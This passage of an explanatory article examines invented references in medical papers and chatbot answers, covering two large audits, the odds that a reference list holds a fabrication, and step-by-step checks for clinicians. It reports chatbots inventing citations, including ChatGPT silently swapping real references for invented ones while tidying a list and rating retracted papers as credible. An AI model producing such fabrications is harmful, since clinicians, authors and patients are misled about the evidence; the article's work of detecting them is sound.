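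Most of the affected papers had one or two invented references, but 246 had three or more. In one of the worst cases, a 2025 paper on surgical techniques for diverting urine after bladder removal, 18 of the 30 references checked did not exist. CIDRAP reports that all 18 fit the paper's narrow subject and named real urologists. In Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026), Topaz said that other papers were already citing some of the invented references and that some had reached systematic reviews. At the time of the audit, publishers had acted on about 45 of the affected papers and had taken no action on the other 98.4%.

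The audit probably missed many invented references because it left out the 23% of references that had no PMID. Chatbots often omit identifiers from the references they invent. In the neurocritical care study, more than half of the invented references had neither a DOI nor a PMID. An audit like this would skip those unless someone had added a PMID later.

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a different method on 111 million references. The references came from three preprint servers, where authors post papers before peer review, and a 10% sample of recent papers in PubMed Central. They searched for every title in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, used a language model to remove references to non-academic sources and clean up badly extracted titles, and then tried Google Scholar.

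Some titles match no database record, because of formatting problems or because no database lists the work. The share of unmatched titles was fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose. Zhao, Wang and colleagues treated the early level as ordinary error and the increase as an estimate of invented references. By August 2025, that increase was 0.27% of references in PubMed Central and 0.21% on bioRxiv, a preprint server for biology. Across all four collections, they estimate 146,932 invented references for 2025, assuming the trend to August continued for the rest of the year.

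The two audits' estimates for medical journals differ by a factor of about 20. The *Lancet* audit checked about 39 references per paper, so its rate for the end of 2025 works out at about 0.013% of references, compared with 0.27% in the other audit. The *Lancet* method flags individual references and applies filters to avoid false accusations, so it misses some invented references, including those with no PMID. The other audit's method, based on excess mismatches, can catch those, but it could also count real works that recent authors cite more often and that databases don't list. The true share may well lie between the two figures.

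Zhao, Wang and colleagues also found that, in PubMed Central, the share of papers in which up to 10% of the references had no match grew by 1.43 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match grew by only 0.018 points. Most of the references in an affected paper will therefore usually be sound.

A journal's reputation is only a rough guide to whether its references are real. Journals in the top tenth for impact had markedly lower rates of invented references and those in the bottom tenth had markedly higher ones, but the researchers found no consistent pattern in between. Peer review did not catch most invented references. The researchers followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals, and 85.3% of the references they classed as invented were still in the published versions.

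### Did chatbots put them there?

Neither audit can show that a chatbot produced any particular invented reference. According to CIDRAP, Topaz and colleagues say such references could also come from deliberate misconduct or from paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts. Two people were core coauthors of 11 papers in one surgical journal in 2025, and those papers contained 15 invented references on subjects as far apart as gene-editing diagnostics and gut bacteria. Paper mills may use chatbots, so these explanations can overlap. Changes in which journals PubMed Central includes could also have affected the trend.

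The main evidence in the *Lancet* audit linking chatbots to invented references is timing. Invented references began to rise sharply in mid-2024, and Topaz and colleagues suggest that this fits the spread of chatbots in late 2022 and 2023 plus the 100 to 200 days journals take to publish a paper. But publication delay can't fully explain the timing, because Zhao, Wang and colleagues found that the steepest rise also began in mid-2024 on preprint servers, where papers appear much sooner after submission. They suggest that authors began to rely on AI for wording first and for references later, when chatbots gained search and research assistants.

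Their second line of evidence comes from arXiv, a preprint server used mainly in physics, mathematics and computer science. Subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing had higher rates of invented references (r = 0.44), and so did individual papers with more of these signs. This makes it likely that language models caused much of the rise, but other causes are possible. For example, authors in a hurry may both use AI more and check their references less.

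In a few cases, someone has traced the cause. Fiorillo describes an article on wildlife disease policy, published in *Environment and Planning E* in March 2024, that cited a paper dated 2026. The lead author had started with an accurate list from a master's thesis and used ChatGPT to format and update it, without telling the coauthors. ChatGPT replaced some of the real references with invented ones. A chatbot can therefore put invented references into an accurate list even if nobody asks it to find papers.

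### What a rate means for a whole list

A rate of 7.13% per reference, which Bernstein and colleagues found for ChatGPT-5 in orthopaedics, may sound low. But a reader usually receives a list, and the median answer in that study had eight references. If a share *p* of references is invented and each reference is independent of the others, the chance that a list of *n* contains at least one invented reference is:

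1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.0713 and *n* = 8, the chance is about 45%.

However, references in the same answer tend to be right or wrong together. In the orthopaedic study, 49.34% of references were correct in every detail. If they were independent, only about 0.4% of eight-reference lists would be entirely correct, or one or two of the 350 answers. The actual number was 28, partly because some lists had as few as three references.

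Clustering puts the same number of invented references in fewer lists. The table shows the chance that a list of eight references contains at least one invented reference, for three fabrication rates and three levels of correlation between references in the same answer. The calculation assumes that each answer has its own fabrication rate and that these rates follow a beta distribution, a standard model for proportions.

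| Share of references invented | Independent references | Correlation of 0.1 | Correlation of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 6% | 4% |
| 7.13% | 45% | 35% | 27% |
| 27% | 92% | 84% | 72% |

The middle row uses the orthopaedic rate, and the bottom row uses the rate for GPT-5.3 working from memory in the neurocritical care study. Bernstein and colleagues don't give the share of answers with an invented reference, but they report a median of zero invented references per answer and an upper quartile of one. Between about a quarter and a half of the answers therefore contained at least one. All three figures in the middle row are consistent with that range.

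Seifi and Seyfi report every list separately, which shows that invented references cluster in some lists. GPT-5.3 invented 27% of its references overall. If each reference had the same independent chance of being invented, only about 4% of its lists of ten would have had no invented references, but two of its ten lists had none.

If invented references tend to cluster in the same answer, finding one is a reason to distrust the rest of the list. With a rate of 7.13% and a correlation of 0.25, each other reference in that answer would have about a 30% chance of being invented too.

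Good results from a spot check are less informative. Suppose a reader checks two of the eight references and both are real. The chance that at least one of the other six is invented is still about 17% with that correlation, and 36% if the references are independent.

### How to check a reference

A reader can check a reference by searching for the title, opening the record, comparing the details, and then reading the paper to see whether it supports the claim.

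Searching for the title is the best way to start because the title identifies one paper and can be searched in any database. PubMed covers most clinical journal articles. Google Scholar, Crossref or a library catalogue may be better for books, reports and guidelines.

If a search for the exact title finds nothing, the paper may still exist. Bernstein and colleagues checked 2,736 references and found wrong titles in 840, but they counted only 195 references as fabricated. So at least 645 of the wrong titles, about three quarters, were in references to real papers. A second search should combine a few distinctive words from the title with the first author's surname.

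Researchers such as Linardon and colleagues also search several more databases, the journal issue and the publisher's website, because they have to establish that a paper doesn't exist. A clinician only needs to know whether the reference is usable, so they can reasonably discard one they can't find in two or three searches.

A reader can check a reference by looking for the paper itself in PubMed or on the journal's website. A title in a list of search results does not prove that the paper exists. Zhao, Wang and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that they could not link to any real publication. These entries exist because other papers have cited the invented work. The researchers' method accepted a title if several papers had cited it, so it would have missed an invented reference that enough authors had copied.

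A working link is not enough to confirm a reference either. In the mental health study, 21 of the 33 DOIs on invented references led to unrelated articles, so someone who checked only that the link worked would have accepted those 21 references. But a wrong DOI doesn't prove that a reference is invented, because GPT-4o also often gave wrong DOIs for real papers.

**Comparing the authors, journal and year** catches references that combine two papers. It also catches real titles with the wrong authors, which were common in Topaz and colleagues' test of 26 models. In the orthopaedic study, the journal was wrong in 18.9% of references, the authors in 16.2% and the year in 7.2%. If the title matches but other details don't, the reader should copy all the details from the record instead of correcting the chatbot's version piece by piece.

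A familiar author's name doesn't mean the reference is real. On arXiv, real researchers named in invented references had published 69% more papers on average than those named in comparable real references. In medicine, the earliest studies found that chatbots also tend to name people who have published on the subject.

**The fourth step is to read whether the paper's content supports the claim.** The first three steps can't show this. Bernstein and colleagues did not check it either, and they describe their figure of 49.34% fully correct references as an upper limit on how many a clinician could rely on. The abstract is often enough to rule a paper out, for example if the study was of a different drug or different patients. To check a claim about a dose, a risk estimate or a subgroup of patients, the reader usually needs the full text.

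The PubMed record also shows whether the journal has retracted the paper, which a chatbot may not mention. Fiorillo cites a commentary reporting that in 2023 ChatGPT failed to flag known retracted papers and rated them as highly credible.

The table shows what to do with the most common results.

| Result of the search | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Title, authors and journal all match | The paper exists | Read it to see whether it supports the claim |
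| Title matches, but the authors, year or identifier don't | A real paper with errors in the reference | Copy the details from the record, then read the paper |
| Title is similar, but not the same | A garbled title, or a mixture of two papers | Read the closest match before deciding whether to use it |
| Title appears only in other papers' reference lists | Other authors may have copied an invented reference | Don't use it unless the journal's website has the paper |
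| Nothing matches, and the identifier leads to another subject | Probably invented | Discard it and check the rest of the list |

The same steps work for checking a reference in a published review. They are most useful when a surprising or important statement depends on a single citation.

### Are there any shortcuts?

A missing identifier is a weak warning sign that a reference is invented. In the neurocritical care study, 46 of the 102 references with no DOI or PMID were invented (45%), compared with 39 of the 198 that had at least one (20%).

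References with an identifier were therefore less likely to be invented, but one in five still was, and the exact figures depend on the three models tested. DeepSeek-V3 gave an identifier with all eight references it invented, so looking for missing identifiers would not have caught any of them. Seifi and Seyfi report that three invented references had identifiers that resolved correctly, which they call the most dangerous case.

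The appearance of a reference doesn't help a human reader much. Naser trained software to separate confirmed references from suspect ones using only their text, including features such as title length and the number of authors. The best version had an AUC of 0.876 (0.5 is chance) and averaged 0.834 on references from models it had not seen in training. It combined 27 small clues that a person could not weigh by eye. The best single clue, the year, had an AUC of only 0.619.

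For example, 22% of the confirmed references used "et al.", compared with 5% of the suspect ones. Its absence is only weak evidence that a reference is invented, because 78% of the confirmed references didn't use it either. The software was also trained on labels set at Naser's strict cut-off, which classed many real papers as hallucinated.

Agreement between models is a much better sign that a reference is real. Naser compared the titles that ten models gave for the same requests. At the strict cut-off, 16.5% of the titles that only one model gave matched a real paper, compared with 87.4% of those that two models gave and 95.6% of those that three or more gave. Within that last group, the rate was 91.8% for exactly three models and 97% for five or more.

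Asking a chatbot the same question more than once can help in the same way. Of the titles a model gave in only one of three runs, 28.6% matched a real paper, compared with 88.9% of those it gave at least twice. A model repeats the title of a real paper that appears often in its training text, while an invented title can differ each time. The librarians who tested Copilot saw the same pattern.

These figures probably exaggerate how well agreement works when models answer from memory, because they seem to include papers that the models chose from the lists Naser supplied. Several models choosing from the same list would agree on real papers without recalling anything. Agreement is also weaker evidence when the models are closely related. On a scale from 0 to 1, the titles given by GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano had an overlap of 0.54, while most pairs scored between 0.15 and 0.25.

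Chatbots also agree more often on famous papers. The confirmed references in Naser's audit were mostly to papers with far more citations than is usual in the four fields, where typical medians are 50 to 100. A clinician who kept only the papers that three chatbots agreed on would lose many recent, specialised or less-cited studies, which may be the ones a difficult case requires. Pasting a title into PubMed is faster than asking three chatbots and gives a more definite answer.

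### What journals and professional bodies ask for

Journals' rules have mostly focused on disclosure. The JAMA Network has required authors to disclose AI use since August 2023, according to a MedPage Today article reposted by Awesome Capital (2026). BMJ Group added mandatory questions about AI use in April 2024. In *Academ-AI*, Glynn (2024) writes that academic publishers generally agree AI use should be disclosed in the published article, and documents papers that appear to have used AI without disclosing it.

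An editor can learn from a disclosure that the author used AI, but not whether anyone looked up the references. Disclosure also depends on honesty, and Roy Perlis, who has researched these disclosures, told MedPage Today that authors greatly underreport their AI use. Perlis still sees a benefit, because being asked about AI use makes authors consider, at least briefly, that they are responsible for everything in the article.

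Fiorillo reports that journals are adopting rules that require a person to verify references, and that Springer Nature's policies require authors to declare AI assistance and emphasise human oversight. Springer Nature still published a machine-learning textbook in April 2025 that cited works that don't exist, and retracted it that July after readers raised concerns. The preprint server arXiv has introduced its first sanctions for AI-related errors, according to The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines*.

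Topaz and colleagues want publishers to check every reference automatically before peer review, and to screen papers they have already published. They also want databases such as PubMed to add information about reference integrity to each record. Fiorillo describes a proposal to require an identifier with every reference, so that software can flag any that are missing or invalid. This check would miss many invented references because they carry a valid DOI that belongs to another paper, so the software would also have to compare the title in the reference with the title in the DOI's record.

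Specialist fields have begun to write their own procedures for checking references. Jung, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Citation integrity in the AI era*, propose a layered system of checks for journals on digestive and liver disease. They are concerned about both invented papers and real ones that don't support the text, because either could distort a risk estimate, patient selection criteria or a treatment recommendation.

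Professional bodies' principles are less specific. In *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* (2026), the American Medical Association calls for AI that is clinically validated and used responsibly and transparently, with patient safety first. That is a reason for doctors to check references, but it doesn't explain how. In a commentary on the *Lancet* audit, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara said more directly that authors must be accountable for the whole manuscript, including its references.

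### When is checking worth the time?

Checking references reduces the time a chatbot saves. If it takes one minute to find a paper and two more to read the abstract, checking eight references takes 24 minutes. Those times are assumptions, but they show why few doctors would check a whole list between patients.

The benefit to weigh against this risk is uncertain. More than three quarters of the doctors in the AMA survey believed that AI improves their ability to care for patients, but their belief is weak evidence that it does. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors worked through complex written cases. Doctors who could use GPT-4 alongside their usual resources had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without GPT-4. After adjustment, the difference was 2 percentage points (95%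 confidence interval −4 to 8).

GPT-4 working alone scored 92% on the same cases, so the doctors had access to better answers than they gave. The trial used an older model and tested diagnosis rather than literature searching, but it shows that a tool's performance on its own is a poor guide to how much it will help its user.

The time a doctor spends checking should depend on what they will do with the answer. A doctor who asks a chatbot for background on an unfamiliar disease may not need to check any references, because no decision depends on them yet. If the answer would change a dose, a drug or the choice to operate, the doctor needs to read the one or two papers behind that recommendation, which would take three to six minutes on the same assumptions, or longer if the abstract isn't enough. For a common question, opening the current guideline may be quicker.

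How long checking takes also depends on the tool. With a service that copies references from a database, the first three steps usually take seconds, and most of the time goes on reading. With a chatbot that answers from memory, a doctor may spend several minutes looking for papers that don't exist, so it is often better to start with a PubMed search.

Anyone writing a paper, a guideline or a leaflet for patients should check every reference, because other people will rely on them and may copy them. They should do the last check after any AI tool has formatted or edited the text, because the wildlife article's references were accurate until ChatGPT tidied them up.
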